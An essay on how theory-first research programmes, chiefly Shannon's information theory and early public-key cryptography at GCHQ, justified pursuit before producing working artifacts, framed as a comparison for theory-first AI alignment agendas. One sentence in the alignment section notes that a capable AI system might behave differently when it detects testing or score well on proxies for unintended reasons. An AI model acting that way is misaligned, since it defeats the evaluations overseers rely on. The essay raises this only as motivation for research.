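# How theory-first research programmes earned credibility before they produced anything that worked

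## Choosing to pursue a theory before it has produced anything

In a theory-first programme, researchers spend years producing mainly definitions, theorems and arguments, working towards a use that does not yet exist. Public-key cryptography was such a programme in 1975. Two people who wanted to write to each other in secret then had to share a key first, usually by meeting or by trusting a courier. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, devised a scheme that let two strangers agree on a key over a line that anyone might tap, and sent it to a computing journal. No product used the scheme, and a referee had almost no published work to compare it with. The journal had to decide whether the idea deserved other people's time, and it rejected the paper.

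What evidence did funders, referees and young researchers have at the time for backing programmes like this one? Which of the standards they could have used are fair to apply today to research that has not yet produced practical results in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend?

A working artifact is a device, program, protocol or institution that does the intended job outside a demonstration, such as a browser that sets up an encrypted connection with a shop. A run-through on a blackboard doesn't count. Advance evidence is evidence of a programme's promise that was available before any working artifact existed. It might be an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not necessarily how to build it, or an impossibility result, which proves that no method of a stated kind can achieve a stated goal. A toy demonstration shows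 a method working on a case far smaller or simpler than the intended one. Researchers can also commit to a failure condition, a result they name in advance that would count against the programme.

### Acceptance and pursuit

The journal did not have to believe that Merkle's scheme was secure. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true or reliable, from pursuing it, which means spending effort on it. Earlier writers had tended to treat the two as one. According to Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (2017), Laudan wanted to answer the charge that scientists are irrational because they sometimes take up theories with less support than their rivals. That charge is mostly answered if working on a theory does not commit scientists to believing it. The chemist Berzelius,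 for example, did extensive work on atomic weights while setting out all the difficulties he could find in Dalton's atomic theory, in order to learn whether to accept it.

Not everyone thinks that pursuing a theory can be separated so easily from accepting it. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that someone who wants true beliefs should work on the best-supported theory, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. Nyrup finds this unconvincing, with good reason. One way to pursue a theory is to test it, and a reliable test of a false theory gives us the true belief that it is false. There may also be little left to learn from a well-supported theory, while most of the consequences of an untested one have still to be worked out. Physicists have sometimes even kept working on a hypothesis after the evidence had turned against it. By the end of 1990 they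 regarded the "fifth force", a supposed weak force with a range of around a hundred metres, as refuted. Some continued the experiments anyway, because the apparatus was already built and further runs were a cheap way to refine techniques and check for other departures from Newton's law of gravitation.

So weak evidence can be enough to justify pursuing a theory, as long as there is some reason to think the work will teach somebody something. Merkle's scheme arguably met that condition, because readers could attack it, and even a successful attack would have been informative.

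The standards for pursuing a theory are different from those for accepting it, not just lower. Duerr and Fischer (2025) point out in *Rationally warranted promise* that researchers choosing what to work on may rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for belief, but that they also look for things a believer need not care about. One is whether an idea will generate further ideas, which a true theory may no longer do.

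### What makes pursuit reasonable

Laudan proposed choosing which theories to pursue by how fast they are progressing. He measured a theory's effectiveness by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it faces. The rate of progress of a research tradition (a family of theories with shared assumptions) is the change in that effectiveness over a period. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, quotes the resulting rule that it is always rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals. Acceptance depends instead on total effectiveness. Suppose one tradition has solved two hundred problems and solves one more each year, while a newcomer has solved ten and solves five more each year. Other things equal, a scientist should accept the first but can reasonably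 work on the second.

General relativity is a problem for Laudan's rule. Duerr and Fischer recall that after a productive first decade, the theory stagnated outside the mainstream of physics from about 1925 to 1955, then revived in the later 1950s. Few people were working on it during the stagnation, so they solved few problems. A funder who sees a slow rate of progress may therefore be learning more about fashion than about the theory. Laudan can reply that the wording Moser quotes makes a higher rate sufficient for rational pursuit but doesn't make it necessary. But then Laudan has no advice for the journal in 1975, because a brand-new scheme has no rate of progress to measure.

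Moser also complains that researchers can raise Laudan's score with makeshift repairs, since each repair solves a problem and so counts as progress. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had already proposed a test meant to catch this. He held that a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a set of hints about how to extend and repair everything else. A change to the programme is theoretically progressive if it predicts some new fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates when its members only adjust it to fit unfavourable results that are already known. Nyrup borrows an example from Alan Musgrave. Lavoisier's chemistry implied that oxygen can be extracted from every acid. Hydrochloric acid contains none, but finding that out was itself a discovery, whereas Musgrave thought the defenders of phlogiston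 offered little beyond explanations after the fact.

Mathematics does not predict facts about nature in this way, so the test needs adapting for a theory-first programme. The nearest equivalent is probably a definition that settles questions its authors did not have in mind, rather than one they amend after every counterexample.

Paul Feyerabend thought Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes had no practical force. A programme that looks degenerate today may be at the start of a long advance, so its record never obliges anyone to abandon it. Lakatos largely conceded this, allowing that scientists may stick with a degenerating programme if they are honest about the risk. Musgrave and Philip Quinn disagreed. Musgrave compared the choice to one between two roads round a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked. An avalanche could close either in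 the next five minutes, but a traveller still has good reason to prefer the first. Quinn compared it to a poor shot choosing whether to hunt rabbits or tigers, where admitting the danger does not make hunting tigers sensible. These replies work as long as people can make reasonable forecasts about research. Someone who denies that they can has no grounds for preferring any programme to another.

Lakatos thought individuals could pursue what they liked, but editors should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and foundations should refuse to fund them. As Nyrup points out, it is odd to stop there, because a good reason for an editor to reject this work is also a reason for a scientist not to pursue it. A better distinction, which Nyrup takes from Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, is between what someone in a field should work on and what a particular person should work on. A field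 can have room for a theory that is unlikely to succeed, even if it would be a poor choice for a student with one thesis to write.

The third account, the economic one, starts from scarcity. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who first worked it out, observed that hypotheses arrive in a flood while checking any one of them is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". The sensible thing is to ask what a line of work is likely to teach and what it will cost. Nyrup turns this into a calculation. In the simplest version a hypothesis h is either true or false, and the people who study it end up accepting it, rejecting it or still undecided. Write e for where they end up and u for how valuable it is to end up there. The expected value of pursuing h is then

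EU(pursue h) = P(h) × Σ P(e | h, pursue h) × u(e, h) + P(not h) × Σ P(e | not h, pursue h) × u(e, not h)

where each sum runs over the possible values of e.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a cipher scheme has a one in ten chance of being sound. Learning that it is sound would be worth 100, learning that it is broken would be worth 5, and staying undecided would be worth nothing. Studying the scheme never gives a wrong answer, and it settles the question half the time if the scheme is sound and four times in five if it is broken. Pursuing it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5, or 8.6. A routine refinement, by comparison, has a 90 per cent chance of working and is certain to give a clear answer. It is worth 5 if it works and nothing if it does not, so pursuing it is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. If both require the same resources, the cipher scheme is the better choice,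 and about two-fifths of its value comes from the chance of learning that it is broken.

Costs are hard to weigh against expected knowledge, because it is not obvious that the two can be measured on the same scale. Nyrup leans towards treating the budget as a limit and asking which set of projects is most promising within it. That set may not consist of the best individual projects. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, give a case where one of the most promising theories would use the entire budget, while the same money could fund both an equally promising theory and a slightly weaker one, so a funder may do better with the pair.

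*Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (Virmajoki 2023) discusses an argument, which Jamie Shaw draws from Feyerabend, that people can recognise a theory's promise only in retrospect. They judge promise by what they currently know, and a successful programme may overturn that knowledge. A referee in 1975 who assumed that secrecy needs a prior shared secret would have marked Merkle down for dropping that assumption, which turned out to be unnecessary. Virmajoki answers that foresight can be useful without predicting results. Funders of fusion experiments cannot say whether fusion power will ever be commercial, but they can judge whether the experiments are good enough to settle the question. That seems right for fusion, where the experiment ends in a measurement. It applies to a theory-first programme only if the programme has a comparable test, which is one reason it matters whether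 its members have said what would count as failure.

Duerr and Fischer offer the most recent version, which they call the virtue-economic account. They count as benefits the qualities that scientists prize in theories, such as explanatory power, unification of separate phenomena, coherence with the rest of knowledge, and fertility. A theory needs only a reasonable prospect of achieving these. The costs are mainly mental effort, and an idea takes less effort to pursue if it is simple, resembles something researchers already know how to handle, or comes with a plan for its own development. A competent and impartial judge then weighs the benefits against the costs, usually without putting a number on the result.

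Two competent judges may give simplicity and scope different weights, and Laudan had warned that theory choice could come down to each scientist's private reasons. Duerr and Fischer answer that judges must adjust their weights until they fit both a general view of science and a set of exemplary theories, including relativity and Bohr's atom. They expect judges who do this to end up fairly close together. Even if they do, they could all be wrong about what makes a theory promising, because they would have set their weights using theories famous for having succeeded.

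Philosophers built these accounts mostly for theories that explain nature, not for technologies such as ciphers or auctions. Duerr and Fischer leave technological benefits and material costs for later work, though these are a large part of what a funder wants to know about a cipher or an auction. Still, the journal in 1975 could at least have used the economic account to work out what to ask about a scheme with no history, which it could not have done with Laudan's rule or Lakatos's.

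### Alignment and the historical cases

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large set of numerical weights in a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. A system may score well for reasons its developers never intended. Testing can miss this because nobody can try every situation the system will meet, and because a capable system might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

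An alignment agenda is a research plan for dealing with this problem. Many agendas are experimental, meaning that researchers change how they train an existing model and measure what happens. Others are theory-first. Their proponents look for definitions and proofs that would hold in general, because they worry mainly about systems that do not exist yet or want assurances that no finite set of tests could provide. In agent foundations, the agenda most closely linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, researchers seek a mathematical account of ideal reasoning and agency. Researchers in mechanistic estimation try to work out how a neural network behaves from its weights, without running sample inputs through it. Anyone deciding whether to fund or join such work is in roughly the same position as the journal in 1975.

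Four older programmes supply most of the comparison:

- Information theory began in 1948, when Claude Shannon proved how much data a noisy channel can reliably carry, and engineers had to wait until 1993 for practical codes that came close to the limit.
- Public-key cryptography grew out of work by a handful of researchers in the mid-1970s and reached ordinary users through web browsers in the mid-1990s.
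- Formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, took shape in the late 1960s, and by 2009 a team had verified an operating-system kernel.
- Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome, dates from about 1960 and had its best-known early application in the American spectrum auctions of 1994.

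People remember these four programmes because they worked, so drawing lessons from them alone creates selection bias. A striking early theorem in all four, for example, would not be evidence of promise if forgotten failures had produced such theorems just as often. How far a sign should change anyone's estimate of a programme's chances depends on the ratio of its frequency among successes to its frequency among failures. The comparison therefore has to include failures, as well as unresolved cases such as string theory, for which the philosopher Richard Dawid has argued on grounds other than experiment. People also tidy the stories that survive. Lakatos defended his method by showing how well it fitted the history of science, but he used episodes reconstructed as they could or should have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*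 records the objection from historians and philosophers that this was not genuine history and so not a fair test. Textbooks also tidy history, though less deliberately, when they omit false starts and put theorems in a sensible order. A reader who learns about public-key cryptography this way will find it hard to see why any journal hesitated to publish it.

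## Proved limits: information theory from 1948 to codes near capacity

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, proved that a noisy channel has a definite capacity. Some code can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any rate below that capacity, but no code can do so at a rate above it. Engineers could already reduce errors by increasing the power or repeating the message, but making errors very rare by repetition would take so many repeats that almost nothing new got through. Shannon's proof showed that this loss of speed, which had seemed unavoidable, could be avoided with the right code.

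Nobody yet knew how to build such a code, but engineers could immediately calculate the capacity of a real channel and measure how far their equipment fell short of it.

### Entropy, channels and capacity

Shannon left the meaning of messages out of the theory. A transmitter has to cope with whichever message comes along, so what matters is how many messages are possible and how likely each one is. If a source produces independent symbols with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its entropy in bits per symbol is

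H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.5 bits per toss, because its tosses are easier to guess.

Shannon derived this formula from reasonable requirements on a measure of uncertainty. One is that breaking a choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged. But he added that the theory did not need the derivation: "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications."

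A channel is whatever carries the signal, and its mathematical description is the probability of each output given each input. Information gets through at the rate R = H(x) − H_y(x), the entropy of the input minus the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. The capacity C is the largest value of R that any source can achieve. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Its rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong and would need another 81 bits a second to find out. If a line is so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input, its rate is zero. Subtracting only the errors would give 500 bits a second, because half the digits still arrive correct by chance, but the receiver could match that by tossing a coin.

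The usual textbook example of a noisy channel is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with the same probability p. Its capacity is 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With p = 0.11, the capacity is almost exactly half a bit per use. Suppose the sender repeats each bit three times, which cuts the rate to 1/3, and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong when at least two copies flip, which has probability 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4 per cent. Sending five copies reduces the errors to 1.1 per cent but cuts the rate to 1/5. By Shannon's theorem, there are codes that make errors as rare as anyone likes at rates of 0.4 or even 0.49.

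### Why good codes exist

The proof is easiest to follow on this channel, though Shannon's version covers many others. Suppose the sender wants to convey 4,000 message bits in 10,000 uses of the channel, a rate of 0.4. There are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. The sender assigns each one a codeword of 10,000 bits by tossing a fair coin for every bit, and gives the receiver the whole list. The channel flips about 1,100 of the 10,000 bits. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received word in at most 1,200 places and, if there is exactly one, takes it to be the one sent.

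The receiver misses the right codeword if the channel flips more than 1,200 bits, which happens less than once in a thousand blocks. A wrong codeword may also lie within 1,200 flips of the received word. At most 2⁵²⁹⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible words are that close, so a codeword made by coin tosses has at most a 2⁻⁴⁷⁰⁶ chance of being one of them. With 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ codewords, the chance that any wrong one is that close is at most 2⁻⁷⁰⁶. Longer blocks make both kinds of failure rarer. For blocks of n bits at rate R, the chance of a wrong match is roughly 2 to the power n(R − (1 − H(p))), which shrinks with increasing n if and only if R is below capacity.

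This calculation gives an average over every list that the coin tosses could have produced. The lists can't all be worse than their average, so at least one must be as good as the average or better. Shannon also pointed out that nearly all of them are close to ideal.

Even so, nobody can use one. The list in this example has more entries than a 1,200-digit number can count, and the receiver would have to search all of it. Shannon conceded that the argument has "some of the deficiencies" of a pure existence proof, and that outside trivial and limiting cases nobody had an explicit series of codes approaching the ideal. He suspected that this was no accident, because it is hard to describe explicitly something that behaves like a random sequence. (James Ellis, at the British signals agency GCHQ, would leave a similar gap in 1970 with a proof that secrecy needs no prior shared secret.)

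Counting received words gives the intuition for the converse, the half of the theorem that rules out reliable communication above capacity. On the 11 per cent channel, noise can turn each codeword of n bits into any of about 2^(0.5n) likely received words. Only 2ⁿ words exist, so a code can have about 2^(0.5n) codewords before their noisy versions overlap and the receiver starts to confuse them. Shannon argued more directly, from the definition of capacity, that transmitting above it leaves the receiver with uncertainty at least equal to the excess. Sending 0.6 bits per use through this channel leaves at least 0.1 bits per use uncertain, whatever the code.

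The converse makes capacity a good target because an engineer can tell how much there is left to gain, and knows that any shortfall comes from the code and not from the channel. But the theorem sets no limit on how much computing the receiver needs, and that was the difficulty for most of the next half-century.

### What a reader could check in 1948

No reader could try out a code near capacity, but there was plenty else to test. Shannon began from new methods of modulation such as pulse-code modulation, in which a transmitter measures the height of a signal many times a second and sends the measurements as digits. Engineers already knew that these methods used extra bandwidth to tolerate more noise. For a channel of bandwidth W hertz, average signal power P and white noise of power N, Shannon's formula

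C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

bits per second gives the best possible rate of exchange. A signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry no more than a signal about 31 times as strong in a band twice as wide. At Bell Labs this was a live engineering question. Shannon wrote a paper on the accuracy and reliability of digital communication with his colleagues Oliver and Pierce, according to Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented*.

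Shannon also applied the theory to telegraphy, an older technology, and used the durations of dots, dashes and spaces to calculate a capacity of 0.539 bits per unit of time. Telegraphers had long given the common letter E the shortest symbol, and the theory explained why this saves time and how much more time could be saved. For a source that produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses an average of exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter, which is easy to check by hand.

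The estimate that ordinary English is about 50 per cent redundant was perhaps more impressive, because several independent methods gave roughly the same answer. In one, Shannon calculated the entropy of statistical approximations to English. In another, an experimenter deleted letters from a passage and asked someone to restore them. If entropy had been an arbitrary definition, there would have been no reason for the results to agree.

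There was also one working code, which Shannon credited to his colleague Richard Hamming. Each block has seven bits. Bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message, and the sender sets bits 4, 2 and 1 so that three sums come out even:

- bits 4, 5, 6 and 7
- bits 2, 3, 6 and 7
- bits 1, 3, 5 and 7

The receiver recalculates the sums, writing 1 for odd and 0 for even. If noise has flipped bit 6, the results are 1, 1, 0, which is binary for 6, the position of the bit to correct.

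Suppose a channel damages at most one bit in each seven-bit block, and the eight possibilities (no error, or an error in any one of the seven positions) are equally likely. Its capacity is 4/7 of a bit per use, and Hamming's code reaches it exactly. Shannon called the example "somewhat unrealistic", and the result did not carry over to harder cases. On the 11 per cent channel, more than one block in six would have two or more flips, which the code cannot correct.

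Much of this evidence was retrospective, since the theory accounted for things engineers already did, and Lakatos would have given that little weight. The capacity theorem was different because it contradicted what engineers expected. A reader could also have noticed that other people were working on similar questions, which was some evidence that the problem was real. Shannon noted that Robert Fano of MIT had independently found substantially the same method of compressing messages, and *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* (Varshney, 2004) describes others who were looking for the same trade-offs in the late 1940s. Cherry (1951) observed in *A History of the Theory of Information* that people had used electrical communication for over a century but had only recently tried to define what they were transmitting or how to measure it.

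### Doubts about the mathematics and the enthusiasm

The leading American probability theorist Joseph Doob reviewed Shannon's 1948 paper in 1949. The American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016) reprints the review. Doob summarised the main results without disputing them, but called the discussion suggestive rather than mathematical and added that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". The reprinted text also has an error in the capacity formula, with signal power in the denominator where Shannon has noise power, so taken literally, capacity would fall as the transmitter got stronger.

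Doob had a point about rigour. In the part on continuous signals, Shannon openly did not aim for the standards of pure mathematics, and promised that the liberties he took with limits could be justified in every case of practical interest. Others fulfilled that promise. Fano supplied the missing step by deriving a minimum error rate from the leftover uncertainty. In 1953 Brockway McMillan proved a key result about the probabilities of long messages for a much wider class of sources, and in 1954 Amiel Feinstein gave a rigorous proof of the coding theorem for channels without memory. In 1955 Peter Elias of MIT showed that, for the binary symmetric channel, the best achievable error rate falls exponentially as blocks get longer. Elias's student Robert Gallager, in a summary quoted in Costello and Forney's *Channel Coding* (2006), also credits him with showing that almost all randomly chosen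 codes are about as good as the best.

The main theorem survived all this, so the gaps turned out not to matter much. To some extent, a reader could have known that in 1949. The argument for the binary symmetric channel is mostly counting, and a competent mathematician could have filled in the details in an afternoon. It was less clear how far the theorem extended, which gave mathematicians a reason to hold off accepting the general version but gave engineers little reason to put off looking for codes.

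By the mid-1950s, enthusiasm was a bigger problem than scepticism. According to *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, only a small group of communications engineers could appreciate the theory's importance in 1948. Within a few years people were applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, warned that it had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and that the boom might collapse overnight once people realised that exciting words like entropy don't solve all their problems. He described the core of information theory as a branch of mathematics whose results are aimed in a specific direction. Whether people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, he argued, has to be established by experiment.

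A theory's following is a poor way to judge it. When a psychologist borrowed the word "capacity", Shannon's proof did not automatically apply, because it holds only for something that satisfies the definition of a channel. The borrowing did not weaken the original theory either. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Pierce's remark that the amount of nonsense written about information theory does not make the theory itself nonsense.

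Doob was still unconvinced three years later. In *Editorial* (1959), he wrote in the field's own journal that an outsider would mainly notice how few theoretical results there were, and that putting the subject's foundations in order seemed to have no effect on its applications. That was a reasonable description at the time. Eleven years after the theorem, no one had a practical code anywhere near capacity.

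### Closing the gap

Engineers measure the distance from the Shannon limit in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels is a doubling of power and 10 is a factor of ten. Without coding, a transmitter needs 7.8 decibels more power than the theoretical minimum to keep errors to one bit in 100,000. The table shows how far later codes reduced this gap. Its figures come from Costello and Forney, except those for the Hamming and Golay codes, which are calculated from the improvements they report. Each figure compares a code with the limit for its own rate, at one wrong bit in 100,000 for all but the last, which is at one in a million.

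| Code | Date | Gap to the limit (dB) | Power used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coding | – | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Hamming, 31-bit blocks | 1950 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Golay, 23-bit blocks | 1949 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| NASA standard (convolutional with Reed–Solomon) | 1970s | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Irregular low-density code, simulated | 2001 | 0.04 | 1.01 |

The early codes look poor partly because they are so short and partly because their decoders first rounded every received signal to a 0 or a 1. Rounding discards information about how clearly each bit arrived, which worsens performance by about 2 decibels.

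For the first two decades most coding theorists used algebra to design codes. They tried to maximise the minimum distance, the smallest number of places in which any two codewords differ, because a larger minimum distance guarantees that the receiver can correct more errors. This work produced the Reed–Solomon codes of 1960, which handle bursts of errors, such as those from a flaw on a magnetic tape. The compact disc standard of 1980 used two of them, and by 2006 they were probably the most widely deployed codes.

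Maximising minimum distance was the wrong way to approach capacity, though. Shannon's theorem is about how often errors occur, and a code can have a few codewords that are very close together and still almost never fail. Turbo codes, for example, have rather poor minimum distances. The field spent years on this substitute even though capacity was a measurable target and Elias had shown in 1955 that codes picked almost at random could reach it.

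Elias also invented convolutional codes, in which the sender computes check bits from a sliding window of the message. Andrew Viterbi published a way to decode them in 1967, originally to prove a bound on errors. Jerry Heller, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then realised that the method was practical with fairly short codes and would save about 6 decibels.

Deep space was the ideal place to use error-correcting codes. The noise in a deep-space receiver is almost exactly the white noise of Shannon's formula, bandwidth is plentiful, and the decoder can be as large as the ground station allows. A fraction of a decibel was worth a great deal of money. The first code to fly, on a Pioneer probe in 1968, saved about 3.3 decibels at the error rate the mission could tolerate. For Voyager in 1977, engineers combined a convolutional code with a Reed–Solomon code that corrected the bursts of errors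 left by the convolutional decoder. That combination became the NASA standard in the table.

Meanwhile, some coding theorists decided their subject was finished. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, Ned Weldon told the others that they had become a small, inbred group cut off from reality, and illustrated the point with a slide of rats in a crowded pen. No written record from the time seems to survive, so Costello and Forney rely on a column that another participant, Bob Lucky, wrote about twenty years later. They suggest that Weldon was describing algebraic coding, which had reached diminishing returns. Irwin Jacobs is supposed to have stood up at the back and held out an integrated circuit as the future of coding. He was right, since electronics became about a million times faster over the next 35 years. Anyone at the workshop could have calculated from the capacity limit that several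 decibels were still available, but not whether anybody would find a practical way to get them.

In a doctoral thesis under Elias, published as a book in 1963, Gallager described low-density parity-check codes, in which each check involves only a few bits. The receiver starts with a probability that each bit is a 1 and repeatedly revises these probabilities using the checks. No computer of the time could do this at a useful speed, and even Codex, a company founded in 1962 partly to exploit Gallager's ideas, never seriously considered building a decoder. Michael Tanner pointed out in 1981 that such decoders would suit parallel chips, but his paper, like Gallager's work, was soon forgotten. Costello and Forney find the neglect easy to explain in the 1960s and 1970s but much harder to explain after that. A funder in 1970 who ranked codes by their performance on existing hardware would have put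 Gallager's near the bottom.

The breakthrough came from outside the coding community. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design in France, was studying a decoder that his colleague Alain Glavieux had suggested putting on a chip, and wondered whether feeding its output back in would improve the result. Berrou, Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva in 1993. In a turbo code, two simple encoders process the same message, one of them in scrambled order. Two decoders then take turns, each passing on only the new evidence about each bit. Many coding theorists assumed the results contained a 3-decibel mistake, but several laboratories confirmed them within a year.

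The theorem helped to settle that argument quickly. It ruled out any code that beat the Shannon limit, but not one that came within 0.7 decibels of it, and anyone with a computer could simulate the code to check. Soon afterwards David MacKay and Daniel Spielman independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. By 2001 another group had designed one that came within 0.04 decibels of the limit in simulation. Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues give a figure of 0.005 decibels in *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*, but this is probably the calculated threshold for an idealised, extremely long code, which was 0.0045 decibels from the limit.

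### What Bell Labs risked

According to Golomb and colleagues, Bell Labs tolerated Shannon's work on information theory but did not encourage it, since it seemed to be of no practical benefit to AT&T. Shannon does not seem to have argued otherwise. Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, describes him as seldom interested in applications.

Bell Labs risked little by letting Shannon work on a theory of communication. He thought about the subject for roughly eight years before publishing, but he needed no laboratory or staff and did other useful work in the meantime. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, recounts that Shannon joined Bell Labs in 1941 to work on cryptography, and that one of his theorems lay behind SIGSALY, the speech scrambler Churchill and Roosevelt used for wartime conversations. If the theory had come to nothing, Bell Labs would have lost part of one mathematician's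 salary and kept an excellent cryptographer. Its managers only had to decide that Shannon was worth employing, which was much easier than judging whether a theory of communication would ever be useful.

Building decoders was the expensive part, and the people who paid for it knew much more. Linkabit, founded by Jacobs, Viterbi and Leonard Kleinrock in 1968, built a prototype Viterbi decoder that filled a rack. By then a customer such as NASA could calculate how many decibels the decoder would save and compare that with the price of a bigger antenna.

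## Candidate schemes and public attack: public-key cryptography

Engineers could measure how far a new error-correcting code fell short of Shannon's limit, but cryptographers had no comparable measure for a new cipher. Shannon's theory identifies ciphers that no amount of computing can break, but they need a random key as long as the message, which is impractical for most uses. Designers of more convenient ciphers could only argue that breaking them would take too long, and the best evidence for that was usually that skilled people had tried and failed.

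In the 1970s two groups worked out how to communicate secretly without sharing a key first. Employees of Britain's GCHQ had a proof that this was possible by 1970 and a workable scheme by 1973, but the agency kept both secret until 1997. A few researchers in California started later, knew nothing about GCHQ's work, and published their ideas while large parts were still missing.

### Ellis's existence proof

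By the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage the vast quantities of secret keys that their communications needed. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that two people cannot communicate securely without a shared secret. Without one, the recipient seemed to be in the same position as an eavesdropper and no better able to understand the message, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative.

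Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Labs about secure telephone calls. In the scheme it described, the recipient adds enough noise to the line to drown out the caller's voice, then subtracts it. An eavesdropper can't subtract the noise, because only the recipient knows exactly what it was. The system was impractical, but it was a counterexample to the principle everyone had found obvious. The recipient doesn't need a secret agreed in advance if he takes part in the encryption.

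One night in bed Ellis asked himself whether this could work for digital messages, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could in principle. His proof, which he wrote up in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (1970), uses three look-up tables that everyone has copies of, including the eavesdropper.

- M1 is a list. The recipient picks a secret number k at random, looks up the k-th entry, x, and sends x to the sender.
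- M2 has a column for every possible x. The sender goes to column x, looks up the entry z for the message p, and sends z back.
- M3 undoes M2, but its columns are in order of k rather than x. The recipient goes to column k, looks up z and finds p.

Suppose keys and messages are numbers from 1 to 5. The recipient picks k = 3 and sends 5, the third entry of M1. Column 5 of M2 turns the messages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, so to send message 4, the sender replies with 2. Column 3 of M3 turns 2 back into 4. The eavesdropper sees 5 and 2 but doesn't know which column of M3 to use, so she has to search M1 for the 5, or column 5 of M2 for the 2. This is quick with five entries, but takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps if keys and messages are 100 bits long and the entries are in random order.

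M2 would then have 2²⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could ever build it. Ellis expected readers to object that he was calling 2¹⁰⁰ steps impossible for the eavesdropper while giving the users a far larger table. He replied that a table only describes what a machine does. Any cipher machine is equivalent to some enormous table that nobody writes down, and a compact machine might exist that behaves like these three tables. He claimed only an existence theorem. His attempts to find a practical version had failed, though some had seemed "tantalisingly near to success".

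Unlike Shannon's theorem, Ellis's proof gave no way to tell whether a failed attempt was close. Its value was mostly in refuting the general argument that such schemes were impossible. As Ellis pointed out, anyone who still believed that practical schemes were impossible would now need a reason based on the size and cost of the machinery. That was enough to justify a modest search by people with the right mathematics.

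### Workable schemes that GCHQ did not use

Clifford Cocks arrived at GCHQ in 1973, having just left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. His mentor there described Ellis's problem to him as a really cool one that nobody had got anywhere with, and Cocks solved it at home that evening. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried. Some of them had decided that the idea was crazy and that there must be a reason it couldn't work.

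Cocks (1973) described an encryption scheme in barely a page in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends out the product N. Anyone can use N to encrypt, but decrypting requires the primes. Cocks estimated that the users' work would grow roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits in N, whereas an eavesdropper who tried to factor N would need about N^(1/4) steps. For a 200-digit N, that is around 10⁵⁰ steps.

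Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a different method. It works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the message in the box and sends it, the recipient adds a second lock and returns it, the sender removes the first lock and sends the box again, and the recipient removes the second lock and opens it. Williamson remarked that the method's security depended on nobody finding a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem, but that any method of encryption must depend on something like that.

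Williamson later found a simpler method but was slow to write it up. By the time he did, in August 1976, he was more troubled by the lack of a security proof. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", although he knew that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either. He had also thought of a trick for producing more bits of key than the users transmit. It seemed too good to be true, and he said he would be grateful if anyone could find the flaw. But this was an internal note at a secret agency, so very few people could try.

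GCHQ didn't put any of this into service. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency thought very seriously about how to do it and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, but with the computers of the day his colleagues would have had to build special hardware, and even that would have been very slow. Cocks was one participant recalling events decades later, but Williamson's note supports his account. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes for one exchange, producing 1,600 bits of key. Special hardware could have reached the speed of a telegraph.

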